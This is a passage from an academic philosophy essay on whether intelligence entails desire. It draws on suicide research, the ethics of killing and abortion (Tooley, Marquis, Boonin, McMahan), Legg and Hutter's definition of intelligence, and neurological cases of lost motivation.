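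*Ambivalence model of suicidality* cites a survey in which 94 per cent of suicidal people said they had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. For example, someone may feel unable to bear her pain any longer and also want to be there for her daughter. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, a study of messages that young people sent to a text helpline, found many who expressed this kind of conflict. One wrote, "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die". The messages show what the conflict is like but not how common it is, because people who contact a helpline are probably more torn than those who don't.

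*The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* treats reasons for living and reasons for dying as conflicting goals, since a person cannot achieve one without giving up the other. The paper suggests that this conflict is itself distressing when it goes unresolved, but that awareness of what death would damage may also hold a person back. Someone in this conflict still seems to have desires. Whether she still has an interest in living is a separate question, because what is good for her may differ from what she wants most at the moment.

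### Death as a way out

Edwin Shneidman, an American psychologist who helped found the modern study of suicide, thought that suicidal people are above all trying to stop unbearable psychological pain, and that they seek to end consciousness because it has become painful. He called this pain "psychache" and traced it to frustrated needs, such as the need for love or for some control over one's life.

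Roy Baumeister's *Suicide as Escape from Self* (1990) gives a more detailed sequence. Someone falls badly short of a standard or expectation and blames herself. She becomes painfully aware that she seems inadequate or guilty, which makes her anxious or depressed. To escape this awareness, she retreats into a numb state where she thinks only about immediate, concrete things and avoids the question of what her life means. This narrow thinking weakens the reasons and inhibitions that would normally stop her from harming herself. Death then appeals to her as a more complete escape from self-awareness. Most people who start this sequence do not reach the end, because something else may happen at each step.

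In both Shneidman's and Baumeister's accounts, suicidal people want death only for what they expect it to bring, so their wish to die should weaken if their pain eases or they see another way to ease it. Baumeister's account also implies that an intelligent person may reach this wish while using little of her intelligence, so a high test score at eighteen does not show that a wish to die at forty came from careful thought.

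Some wishes to die fit these accounts less well than others. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish* reports a Dutch survey of 21,294 respondents, of whom 267 had a lasting wish to die without being severely ill. For 50 of them the wish had lasted their whole lives, which is hard to describe as a crisis. When the researchers asked what the wish was like, 138 described it as a desire not to wake up tomorrow and to die in their sleep. Another 50 wanted a natural death that just happens. In Mogensen's terms, these two groups, about seven in ten of the 267, may have had an attitudinal desire for death with little or no behavioural desire to bring it about, the reverse of President Bush's attitude to his compromise with the Democrats.

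*Understanding death wishes in later life*, a review of studies on such wishes, describes older people who see themselves as a wreck, a prisoner or a burden. It also cites work on death wishes that are based on reasons and often occur without clinical depression. *What a wish to die can mean*, based on case studies of 30 terminally ill cancer patients, distinguishes the reasons for a wish to die from what the wish means to the patient and what function it serves. For instance, a patient might say she wants to die partly to find out whether anyone will talk about dying with her. She would then be expressing a desire, but perhaps not a desire to die.

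### Wanting to die and acting on it

Van Orden, Witte and colleagues (2010), in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*, separate the desire for suicide from the capability for it. They think the desire is most dangerous when a person feels she doesn't belong, believes she is a burden on others, and has no hope that either of these will change. She can believe she is a burden even if the people around her don't see her that way. The capability develops separately, as repeated painful or frightening experiences make a person less afraid of pain and death. Few people have both the desire and the capability, which would explain why only a small minority of those who think about suicide attempt it.

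Studies that Van Orden and colleagues review found that depression makes thoughts of suicide much more likely but does not make people who have such thoughts more likely to attempt it. Disorders marked by agitation or poor impulse control do predict attempts among people with suicidal thoughts. These findings suggest that wanting to die and attempting suicide have partly different causes. They are weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of the difference, because being agitated or impulsive is not the same as having got used to pain.

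It is also odd to call the second factor a capability. A person held back by fear is averse to dying, or at least to what dying involves. Hume thought that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and fear is such an impulse. So losing the fear partly changes what she wants, not only what she is able to do.

Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) is the best-known attempt to measure how long the desire to die lasts. Seiden followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from ending their lives between 1937 and 1971, and found that about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. So for most of them, being stopped did more than postpone a suicide.

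What they wanted afterwards is less clear, because Seiden counted only deaths, and someone alive years later may still wish to be dead. The people who were stopped may also have been more ambivalent than those who weren't, and some presumably received treatment because they were stopped. The remaining 6 per cent include later suicides, and even a few per cent is far above the rate in the general population. Still, if the wish to die were normally a settled preference, one would expect many more of these people to have acted on it again.

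### Intelligence scores and suicide

If intelligence determined what people want, very intelligent people should agree about whether to go on living. Sweden's conscription records allow a rough test of this. For decades, almost every young Swedish man took an intelligence test at about eighteen, and national registers recorded much of what happened to him later.

Gunnell, Magnusson and Rasmussen (2005), in *Low intelligence test scores in 18 year old men*, followed 987,308 of these men for between 5 and 26 years, during which 2,811 died by suicide. The risk was two to three times higher among men with the lowest scores than among those with the highest. Conscripts took separate tests of logic, language, spatial ability and technical skill. The logic test had the strongest association with suicide, and each additional point on it was associated with a 12 per cent lower risk. The risk was greatest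 among men who did poorly on the tests but had well-educated parents. This fits Baumeister's view that falling short of expectations matters, though the study did not measure expectations.

The pattern for attempted suicide is similar. Batty, Whitley and colleagues (2010), in *Psychosis alters association between IQ and future risk of attempted suicide*, followed 1,109,475 conscripts for an average of 24 years. Hospitals admitted 17,736 of them, or 1.6 per cent, at least once after an attempt. After adjusting for age and socioeconomic status, the researchers found that an IQ score one standard deviation lower went with a 57 per cent higher risk. The risk rose steadily as scores fell across all nine bands. Education accounted for only part of the association.

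However, Batty and colleagues found no association between intelligence and attempted suicide among the 12,328 men with psychosis, although 13 per cent of these men attempted suicide, compared with 1.5 per cent of the other men. Any protection intelligence gives therefore seems to depend on a person's mental state. The study covers only men, and only attempts that led to hospital treatment.

Emotional control matters too, largely independently of intelligence. In *How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior*, Hansson Bittár, Falkstedt and Sörberg Wallin (2020) studied 48,738 men whom psychologists had interviewed at conscription and rated from one to five for emotional control, meaning how well they coped with stress, anxiety and anger. Over 38 years, lower intelligence and lower emotional control each predicted suicide and attempted suicide, even after allowing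 for the other. Each step down in emotional control raised the odds by 117 per cent in the first decade but by only 44 per cent in the last. For intelligence, also on a five-point scale, the increase fell only from 65 to 53 per cent.

Magnusson and Rasmussen, two of the researchers on the 2005 study, discussed in a Swedish medical journal three possible reasons why test scores at eighteen predict suicide. Psychiatric illness might account for the link, but excluding men with psychiatric diagnoses barely changed its strength. Intelligent people might be better at finding other solutions in an acute crisis. Or childhood difficulties might lead to both poor test results and suicide, in which case intelligence itself would make no difference.

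The second explanation gives intelligence the largest role, and it fits Hume's account of reason well. Two men in the same despair may both want relief, and the one who is better at solving problems is more likely to find a way other than suicide to get it. Their underlying desire is the same, but intelligence changes the means he chooses to satisfy it.

The Swedish studies also measured suicidal acts rather than the wish to die. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so attempt rates could differ even if the wish to die were equally common in every score band. Most men with low scores never attempted suicide, and some men with high scores did. This supports the claim that some people who want to die are intelligent, and it shows that high intelligence does not guarantee a wish to live.

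Other comparisons show the opposite pattern. *Psychosocial characteristics as potential predictors of suicide in adults* describes early work by Rook, who found that Cambridge students with distinguished degrees seemed more prone to suicide than other students. It also cites studies in which countries with higher average test scores had higher suicide rates. But countries differ in many ways besides test scores, and a country can have a high average and a high suicide rate even if its own high scorers are at the lowest risk. The Swedish studies are much better evidence because they follow individuals.

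### Why this desire needs a concept

Intelligence matters to the wish to die in a more basic way, because wanting to die, unlike doing something that happens to be fatal, requires some idea of what death is.

A concept of death can be simple. Developmental psychologists divide the scientific concept into seven parts, including the knowledge that all living things die, that one will die oneself, and that death has causes in the body. Children take about ten years on average to master all seven. Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, argues that a minimal concept needs only two. A creature must grasp that a dead individual does not do what living beings of its kind do, and that it never will again. The other parts are inessential because "Smith has died" would still mean what it means now if we learned that some people will live for ever.

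An animal can react to corpses without having even this minimal concept of death. Ants carry dead ants out of the nest in response to oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. When researchers put oleic acid on live ants, other ants carried them out too, even though they were moving. Monsó concludes that ants can pick out dead individuals without recognising them *as* dead. An animal that had the concept would respond to corpses in varied ways, and could in principle discover that it had made a mistake. In later work with a co-author, Monsó argues that the concept requires relatively little cognitive complexity and is probably fairly common in nature.

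Even if she is right, wanting to die takes more than a minimal concept of death. On Monsó's account, an animal can have that concept without knowing that it will die itself, since it may think of death as something that happens only to others. To want its own death, it would have to apply the concept to itself. To want death as a way out of pain, it would also have to expect that being dead would end the pain. Wanting the pain to stop requires none of this. If Shneidman is right, the desire underneath a suicidal wish may therefore be quite simple, and the person's thinking directs it towards death.

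Other descriptions under which people might want death, such as being gone or never waking up, already contain the idea of a state that does not end. Very young children often think death is like sleep and that people come back from it. A child who thinks this and says she wants to die needs help as much as anyone, but she wants something death would not give her.

### Can animals want to die?

Peña-Guzmán (2017), in *Can nonhuman animals commit suicide?*, challenges the idea that only humans commit suicide. He points out that animals have negative emotions and something like mental illness, and he argues that self-destructive behaviour in humans and other animals varies along a continuum. He also cites the use of animals as models in suicide research, which raises the question of what these animals have in common with suicidal people.

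Peña-Guzmán's paper drew many replies. Mikhalevich (2018) agrees that we cannot rule out animal suicide, but notes that the continuum groups a terminally ill patient's informed decision to die with a scorpion stinging itself. Hadley (2018), in *Post-Darwin skepticism and run-of-the-mill suicide*, grants that animals may be self-conscious but denies that a place on the continuum shows they can kill themselves intentionally. Baum (2018) thinks animals respond to the loss of a companion, which does not require a concept of death. Ristau accepts that many captive animals suffer severely, but thinks the behaviour Peña-Guzmán treats as death rituals has simpler explanations.

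The critics have the stronger argument. A continuum of behaviour may well run from minor self-injury to suicide, but behaviours that look alike can come from desires for different things or from no desire at all. In research on humans, Van Orden and colleagues use the term "suicide attempt" only when a person has some intent to die, and call an injury without that intent self-harm, however serious. By the same standard, an animal that injures itself in a cage may want the distress to stop without wanting to die. Peña-Guzmán may still be right that some animals can want to die, and Monsó's work makes this more plausible. But showing it would require evidence that an animal understood death, applied the idea to itself and acted in order to die.

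### Spinoza and Schopenhauer

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza would have denied that anyone wants to die by nature. In his *Ethics* (1677) he argues that only an external cause can destroy a thing. A thing's definition says what the thing is, so if we consider only the thing itself, we find nothing that could destroy it. He infers that each thing strives, as far as it can, to go on existing, and he takes human desire to be this striving when we are conscious of it. He concludes that causes outside their own nature must have overcome people who kill themselves. Another person may have forced them. They may have chosen a lesser evil to avoid a greater one, as he thought Seneca did when he obeyed a tyrant's order to die. Or hidden external causes may have changed their body and imagination so much that they took on a new nature, contrary to the old one.

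Some of the evidence fits Spinoza's claim that suicide has external causes. Van Orden and colleagues list social isolation, family conflict, unemployment and physical illness among the best-established risk factors, and Seiden's results suggest that the impulse often passes. But Van Orden and colleagues also list mental disorder, and estimate that about 95 per cent of people who die by suicide have one. Depression can run in families and begin without any obvious event. Spinoza could call it external because it is contrary to the person's nature, but then "external" covers whatever leads to suicide, and no evidence could count against his claim. His general principle is also doubtful, since a star burns out by using up its own fuel. And if all desire were a striving to stay alive, it would be very hard to explain the older people who have wanted to die for as long as they can remember.

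Arthur Schopenhauer came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), where he argues that a person who takes his own life wills life and is dissatisfied only with the conditions of his life. Schopenhauer's "will" is a blind striving that he thought underlies everything in nature, so it is much broader than Frankfurt's, which is the desire that moves someone to act. One can accept his observation about suicide without accepting that metaphysics.

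The observation fits many people well, including the young people who texted that they wanted to leave the world without dying and those who had strong wishes both to live and to die. It is also consistent with Shneidman's view that suicidal people seek an end to pain. It fits less well when someone's wish to live has become very weak or when they mainly want to stop being a burden. Schopenhauer could reply that these people too would choose life on better terms. That is probably true of many of them, but it is a claim about what they would want if things were different, and it has to be checked person by person.

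Schopenhauer thought a human being could give up willing. His example was the ascetic, who turns away from life's pleasures as well as its sorrows. If such people have ever existed, they come closer than any suicidal person to having intelligence without desire.

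## Does someone who does not want to live still have an interest in living?

If interests come from desires (line 4 of the argument), then someone with no desire to live seems to have no interest in living, and killing them would take away nothing they had a stake in. Almost everyone rejects that conclusion, so suicidal people have become a standard counterexample to theories that base interests or rights on what a being wants. Most of the discussion comes from the philosophy of abortion, where both sides need a principle about which beings it is wrong to kill. We can assess what these philosophers say about suicidal people without taking a side on abortion.

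Some writers discuss a right to life and others an interest in living. A person might still have the right without the interest if living is no longer good for her.

### Tooley on being able to want to live

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Michael Tooley argued that a being has a right to life only if it can want to go on existing. He starts from what it is to have a right. If a woman asks a friend to smash her vase, the friend does not violate her right to it by doing so. Tooley infers that the obligations that go with a right depend on what its holder wants. On his first analysis, "A has a right to X" means roughly that if A desires X, others have a prima facie obligation (one that stronger reasons could override) not to deprive A of it.

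Tooley also requires that A have experiences and be capable of desiring X, in order to exclude machines. If "desire" meant only a pattern of behaviour, a machine that looked for a socket when its battery ran low would want to recharge, and might have a right to do so.

Tooley next asks what a right to life protects. If some future technology replaced all of a man's memories, beliefs and character traits with different ones, his body would survive, but Tooley thinks we would say that someone had destroyed him. He concludes that the right protects the continued existence of a subject of experiences. To want that, a being must have the concept of such a subject, because nobody can want something to be the case without the concepts it involves. The being must also believe that it is such a subject. Without this conception of itself, Tooley argues, it has no right to life.

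Newborn babies fail this test, and Tooley accepted that they have no right to life, which most people find very hard to believe. He thought that adult cats, dogs and polar bears might have that right. A newborn kitten could have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life.

Tooley saw that the first analysis goes wrong when someone is depressed. He imagines a man whose psychiatrist knows that his depression is temporary. When the man says he wishes he were dead, the psychiatrist, who accepts the theory, kills him. In a second case, someone drugs a man to make him temporarily depressed, then kills him when he says he wants to die. Tooley agrees that both killings are seriously wrong and violate the victim's right to life.

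A sleeping man may also have no desires at the moment, but that does not permit anyone to take his car or kill him. People can distort someone's desires, for instance by convincing him that the gods will reward him if he gives up his life to them, or by conditioning him to want to be a slave. So Tooley revised the analysis. One can violate an individual's right to X if he wants X, or if he would now want it were he not emotionally unbalanced, temporarily unconscious or conditioned to want the opposite. The revised analysis still requires a self-concept, because a depressed or sleeping man has the concepts he would need to want to live.

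The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Self-consciousness and moral status* says that Tooley's exceptions for imbalance and conditioning seem to assume it is always rational to want to go on existing. But someone can wish to die, or lack a wish to live, without being unbalanced or conditioned. Tooley could accept this and say that such a person has given up the right, like the owner of the vase. That may work for someone who clearly asks to die, but not for someone who has merely stopped wanting to live. Suppose one of the older people in the Dutch survey who hoped not to wake up tomorrow was calm and clear-headed. A stranger who killed her without asking would surely violate her rights, and none of Tooley's exceptions explains why.

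The Oxford Uehiro Centre also doubts that rights depend on desires, since a stubborn four-year-old has a right to an education he doesn't want. Tooley discusses the similar case of a child who inherits an estate before he can understand what it is. Tooley is inclined to say that the child will have a right to the estate when he grows up, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. This answer fits schooling poorly, because a child needs schooling before he grows up.

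### Marquis on the loss of a future

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, used cases like these against what he calls the desire account, which explains the wrongness of killing by the victim's desire to live. The account is obviously attractive, because most people want very much to go on living and have to be alive to get most of the other things they want. But we also think it seriously wrong to kill people who are asleep, tired of life or suicidal. These cases refute the account only if it makes a desire to live necessary for killing to be wrong. As Marquis points out, such a desire could still be one sufficient reason among others.

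He also thinks the desire account gets the explanation backwards, since we want to live because life contains things worth having. If their value depended on our wanting to live, a dying young woman could remove what is bad about her early death by changing her desires, which he calls absurd. The Stoics might have disagreed, since they thought death does no harm to someone with the right attitude to it. Still, it is hard to believe that a healthy woman of twenty would lose nothing by dying if someone had talked her out of her wish to live.

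On Marquis's own theory, killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, meaning all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that life would have contained, including those the victim does not care about yet but would come to value. So a young person who survives a suicide attempt and goes on to achieve a great deal had a valuable future even when it seemed worthless to her.

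The theory does not imply that everyone has an interest in living. Marquis thinks that people who are incurably ill, face a future of pain and despair, and wish to die do not suffer a loss if someone ends their lives, though there may be other reasons against doing so. Whether someone has an interest in living depends on what their future would be like. People in despair often find that hard to judge, and Seiden's results suggest that for many people the crisis passes.

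The rescued young person's interest in living may still come from desire, though not from any desire she has now. She will want things later, and perhaps her future is valuable *because* it will satisfy those later desires. Marquis considers a version of this idea and argues that if someone refuses to kill suicidal teenagers because they will want to live later, the same reason protects fetuses. His argument is a problem for defenders of abortion who give that reason, but not for the view that interests depend on desires at some time or other.

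Marquis has a separate objection to Tooley's claim that one must be able to want what one has a right to. In an example he takes from John Stevens, a patient may have a right to a treatment under her insurance policy even though she cannot conceive of the treatment. This example is not decisive, because she can want whatever treatment the policy covers.

### Boonin on corrected desires

David Boonin thought a desire-based theory could handle the case of suicidal people if it counted the right desires. In *A Defense of Abortion* (2003), he replied to Marquis by drawing two distinctions. Two of his critics, Flannagan in *Boonin’s Defense of the Sentience Criterion* (2009) and Beckwith in *Defending Abortion Philosophically*, describe these distinctions.

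An occurrent desire is one that a person is consciously aware of having. A dispositional desire is one she has even when she isn't thinking about it, such as most people's desire to live beyond tomorrow evening. A sleeping man has a dispositional desire to live, so Boonin doesn't need a special exception for sleepers.

The other distinction is between actual and ideal desires. An actual desire is one that a person in fact has, even if it rests on false information or she formed it under duress or when she was too upset to think calmly. An ideal desire is the one she would have without these distortions. Suppose a thirsty woman wants to drink a glass of water and doesn't know it is poisoned. She wants to avoid dying much more than she wants a drink, so her ideal desire is to leave the glass alone.

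On Boonin's principle, an individual has the same right to life as an ordinary adult if it has a future like ours and now desires that this future continue. The desire can be dispositional, ideal, or both.

Boonin's depressed young man is Hans, a teenager who wants to die because his girlfriend has left him. His occurrent desire is to die, so on the simplest desire account killing him would not be seriously wrong. But he may also have dispositional desires that he can satisfy only by staying alive, such as a desire to see his brother grow up, even if he isn't thinking about them. Suppose, though, that for the moment his wish to die is stronger than all such desires together. Boonin then has to correct that wish for Hans's distress and his probable mistake about how long it will last. If Hans were calm and knew how people tend to feel a year after a breakup, he would presumably want to live.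 So his ideal desire is to live, and killing him would thwart it.

Marquis and Boonin agree about Hans, but their theories differ on someone who would have a good future but would not want it even when calm and fully informed. Marquis's theory implies that she would lose something valuable by dying, while Boonin's implies that she has no actual or ideal desire for that future that anyone could thwart. Boonin is right about her if nothing can be good for a person who would reject it with full information, but many philosophers deny that.

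The correction also needs a standard of clear thinking that does not assume a clear thinker would want to live. If we treat the wish to die as proof of distorted thinking, every corrected desire will be a desire to live, and the theory will no longer base interests on what anyone wants.

Beckwith, drawing on an argument of Patrick Lee's, raises a different problem. Hans wanted to live before the breakup and will probably want to again, but a slave whose masters have taught him that he has no interests may never have wanted life or liberty for himself. Boonin can answer that the slave would have wanted them without the indoctrination, so Beckwith changes the case. A scientist alters a fetus's brain before it has had any experiences, so that it can never come to want liberty or a right to life. Boonin then has no undistorted desire to appeal to. Beckwith concludes that rights depend on what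 kind of being one is. One could reply that the scientist wrongs the person who later lives with the altered brain, because slavery will frustrate other desires of hers. But that reply relies on her having other desires, and if a being has none, there are no desires for the method to correct.

### Correcting the desires of a being that cannot reflect

Boonin accepts this limit. He holds that we cannot attribute a desire of any kind to a being that has no actual desires. He therefore dates the right to life from the start of organised activity in the fetus's cortex, between 25 and 32 weeks after conception. He also accepts that, on his theory, an adult in a temporary coma whose brain has lost all the information it held does not have the right to life that other adults have.

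The idea of ideal desires is harder to apply to newborn babies. Boonin defines ideal desires, in a phrase that Flannagan quotes, as "simply the content of actual desires corrected" for the effects of imperfect circumstances. If a baby wants milk, it will still want milk after we take away any false belief or distress. For it to want decades of friendship and work, we would have to give it knowledge and powers of reasoning that it has never had, which amounts to asking what a more sophisticated being would want in its place.

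Boonin answers that a baby's brain has a potential that a grown cow's or pig's does not, and that this potential begins to matter once the baby has some conscious desires. *Boonin on the Future-Like-Ours Argument Against Abortion* (2007) argues that his principle still fails to explain why infanticide is wrong. By appealing to potential, Boonin seems to concede a good deal to Marquis, because his explanation of why killing the baby is wrong now depends mostly on the baby's future and very little on its desire for milk.

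The difficulty is easier to see with a planarian. Suppose it has desires, including a desire to avoid injury. An observer could then correct its choice of means, as with the poisoned water. If something attracts the animal but will injure it, and its aversion to injury is stronger than the attraction, its corrected desire is to stay away. The planarian doesn't need to reflect for this to be true, because it needs only two desires of different strengths, and the observer supplies the fact that the thing will injure it.

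Correcting a planarian's desires might give it an interest in avoiding particular harms, but would not give the worm a corrected desire to go on living. Hans can think clearly about his future on a better day, so what he would want if he were calm and well informed is a fact about him. A planarian that understood its own future would have a mind so different from a real planarian's that we could learn nothing from its wishes about what the worm wants now. A planarian also has no beliefs about its future, so it has no mistaken ones to correct.

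Peter Singer draws a similar line for fish, in a passage that the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes. He argues on behalf of preference utilitarians, who judge actions by how well they satisfy preferences. A fish's struggles on a hook, he says, show that it prefers its pain or fear to end, but not that it prefers continuing to exist over not existing. They therefore give preference utilitarians a reason not to kill the fish painfully, but no reason not to kill it instantly and without distress.

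The Centre replies that a salmon has an interest in getting all the way upstream, even if it has no concept of its own future existence. Killing the salmon painlessly would still frustrate that interest. An animal without any idea of itself could therefore have some stake in staying alive, as a means to something else it wants. The size of that stake would depend on how far into the future its wants extend.

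### Taking an interest in something and having an interest in it

Tooley and Boonin both base an individual's interest in living on what that individual wants or would want. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan calls these preference-interests and distinguishes them from welfare-interests, which are interests in whatever benefits the individual. A toddler who tries to escape a vaccination, for example, still has a welfare-interest in getting it.

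Similarly, Hans has a preference-interest in dying and a welfare-interest in living. So a being can have an interest in something it does not currently want. Line 4 of the argument is false if it means that an individual has an interest in something only while wanting it.

Hans and the toddler do not refute a weaker version of line 4. They already want many things and will want more, and we can explain why living or being healthy is good for them by pointing to what they will later want or enjoy. So they do not show that a being that never wants anything could have welfare-interests. A planarian's lack of a wish to live would not prove that it has no interest in living, but a suicidal person's interest in living gives us no reason to think a planarian has one too. Marquis allows that some non-human mammals may have futures enough like ours to make killing them seriously wrong, but he does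 not try to say which features of a future matter.

### Ties to one's own future

Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that the strength of an individual's present interest in living depends on how good their future would be and on how closely their present mind is tied to it. A very good future can therefore give someone only a weak interest in reaching it, if the ties are weak. In Derek Parfit's account, which *Persons in Prospect* quotes, such ties exist when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or goes on having the same belief or desire.

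McMahan can therefore say that death is worse for a woman of twenty than for a newborn baby, although the baby loses more years. The person who would enjoy the good things in the baby's future would remember nothing of being a newborn and share almost nothing with the baby's present mind. Taylor (2009), in *The Value of Unrealized Possibilities*, reports a related objection that Peter McInerney raised to Marquis: an adult's sentience gives him a stronger relation to his future than a fetus has to its own.

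On McMahan's view, Hans has a strong interest in living, because in five years he will probably remember this month and have much the same character and many of the same affections. Depression may weaken some of these ties to his future self. A person who sees no future makes few plans for it, and Baumeister describes suicidal people as retreating into the immediate present. It would be perverse if weaker ties made their deaths matter much less. McMahan can reply that memory and character usually last through a crisis even when plans do not.

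McMahan treats the strength of an interest in living as a matter of degree, whereas Tooley sets a single threshold for having one. On McMahan's view, a very simple animal would have few ties to its future, so its interest in living would be very slight even if that future had some good in it. If the animal can feel pain, having few ties to its future would not weaken its interest in being free of pain now.

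### Whether dignity counts for or against a wish to die

Some people who want to die care less about how good the future would feel than about whether dementia or dependence would degrade them. Ronald Dworkin and David Velleman both think that dignity can justify helping some patients to die, but they disagree about when. Hershenov argues in *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status* that both are mistaken.

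Velleman argued in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999) that nobody can justify his own death by saying that it would be good for him. In Velleman's view, what is good for a person matters only because the person matters. He imagines a man who has done something horrible and loathes himself. The man can see that certain things are in his interest, but he doesn't care, because he thinks he is worthless. Velleman concludes that if interests get their importance from the person, it is incoherent to destroy the person for the sake of those interests. Hershenov compares this to a church court trying to abolish the church that gives it its authority.

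This counts against most wishes to die, since people who want to die usually want to escape something. The argument is open to question, though. Caring about a suffering friend may lead someone to think the friend would be better off dead, and she need not value the friend any less.

Velleman allows an exception for people who are already losing the capacity for rational thought, which he, following Kant, takes to be the basis of their dignity. He thinks a person who still has this capacity offends against her dignity if she chooses death to avoid a later decline.

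In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin takes nearly the opposite view of the timing. He distinguishes experiential interests, in things we enjoy, from critical interests, in the aims and commitments that give a life its meaning. He discusses Margo, a woman with dementia who paints the same circles every day, loves peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and seems one of the happiest people her visitor knows. He imagines that before her illness she had asked not to be given life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin thinks respect for her autonomy and critical interests requires doctors to follow that decision even if she now pleads to live, because she has not since been competent to revoke it. He admits there might be other reasons to keep her alive.

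Unlike Hans, who has an interest in living although he wants to die, Margo wants to live but may, on Dworkin's view, still have an interest in dying.

Hershenov objects to Velleman that only something with dignity can be degraded. Slavery degrades people because they have great value but others treat them as farm animals. If severe dementia removes the rationality on which a patient's dignity depends, the patient no longer has any dignity, so the illness cannot degrade them.

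He argues against Dworkin that Margo no longer has her old critical interests, because the disease has destroyed the parts of her brain that supported them. A sleeping philosopher still has an interest in philosophy because she can wake up and pursue it, but Margo cannot recover her old aims. Dworkin could answer that an interest in how one's life goes can outlast the state of mind that produced it. Many people think we can wrong the dead by breaking promises to them, although the dead no longer want anything. But even if Margo's earlier interest lasts, it is far from clear that it should outweigh what she wants and enjoys now.

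Hershenov also argues that neither theory explains why we should cure someone like Margo if we could. She doesn't want a cure, and on his reading of Velleman and Dworkin she lacks the capacities that would make a cure matter much for her own sake. He proposes instead that every living thing has an interest in healthy functioning, whether or not it wants to be healthy, and that human beings have the most to lose because a healthy human life contains so much. On this view, a severely depressed person has an interest in recovering even if she no longer wants to. That seems right, but Hershenov's reasoning also gives a blade of grass an interest in sunlight. *Machines as Moral Patients* allows this mindless kind of interest for the sake of argument.

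## Does intelligence bring desires with it?

People who want to die still want things, so they are not examples of intelligence without desire. Some patients with damage deep in the brain are better candidates, because they still reason well but seem to want almost nothing. Some computer scientists also define intelligence without saying what, if anything, an intelligent being wants. A narrower question is whether an intelligent being, whatever else it wants, must want to survive.

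### Defining intelligence without desire

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if she is right. The guess is her action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, she does best to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess.

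Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by adding up how well it would do in every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, modelled as a rule that gives each possible action a probability given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Υ, the agent's "universal intelligence", is the sum of these weighted rewards. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out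 K for every environment.

IBM's Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked would score higher, since keeping such a record helps at least a little in almost every situation.

The formula has no term for what the agent wants. The goal comes from the environment, which determines when rewards occur, and Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works inside. A bored clerk who guesses coin flips because his employer told him to gets the same score as a gambler who wants the money, if they make the same guesses. An agent therefore does not need a goal of its own to count as intelligent.

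To score well on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, an agent must pursue the goals it is given. Someone who could work out the best guesses but never bothered to make them would score no better than someone who couldn't. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense with nothing to apply its intelligence to, but point out that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. Their formula could not identify an intelligent being that wanted nothing, even if one existed.

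Legg and Hutter separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. They describe a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a larger reward for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs up to slide down. Both pursue reward, and the only difference is that the second is better at getting it.

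### Patients who do nothing unless prompted

The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help start and select actions. Damage to them on both sides sometimes leaves a person able to think and move but with almost no tendency to do either unprompted. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, describe this as a failure of spontaneous thought, action or feeling that outside stimulation can completely reverse. The patients typically say that their mind is empty when they are left to themselves. Other neurologists call the condition psychic akinesia or athymhormia.

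*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who lost their drive after toxic damage to the brain. Their intellectual abilities were normal and they had little or no trouble moving. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later described eight patients with a similar loss of drive and preserved intellect.

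The neurologist Michel Habib gives fuller case histories in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004). One patient was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and enjoyed gardening, reading and good food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. Scans showed that very small strokes had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, on both sides. His memory was intact, his concentration was normal and his general intellectual level was high. He could sometimes still teach, though only as a routine. In seven years of appointments he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the neurologist asked him something, then gave a brief and sensible answer. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

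The neurologist Ali-Chérif and colleagues described another patient, a 19-year-old woman who sat down on a bench in her village one morning to rest before going home. Her parents found her there after sunset. On another day she lay down under an umbrella on a beach and got badly sunburnt because she did not move when the shade shifted.

These patients differ from people with severe depression, who may also do very little. The professor showed no sadness or anxiety in seven years. He didn't wish to be dead, but as far as anyone could tell, he had no strong wish to be alive.

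It is less certain that their intelligence is wholly intact. The professor took a test that requires people to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, and he could not find the first rule in 50 attempts. The test demands more initiative than most because nobody tells the patient what to look for, so his failure might reflect a loss of drive, a loss of flexible reasoning, or both.

One patient's recovery helps to separate drive from intelligence. Habib cites a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had small strokes in the thalamus, which the same brain circuits pass through. His drive disappeared, and the strokes also impaired his memory and abstract reasoning. Over the next year his memory and reasoning gradually recovered, but his drive did not.

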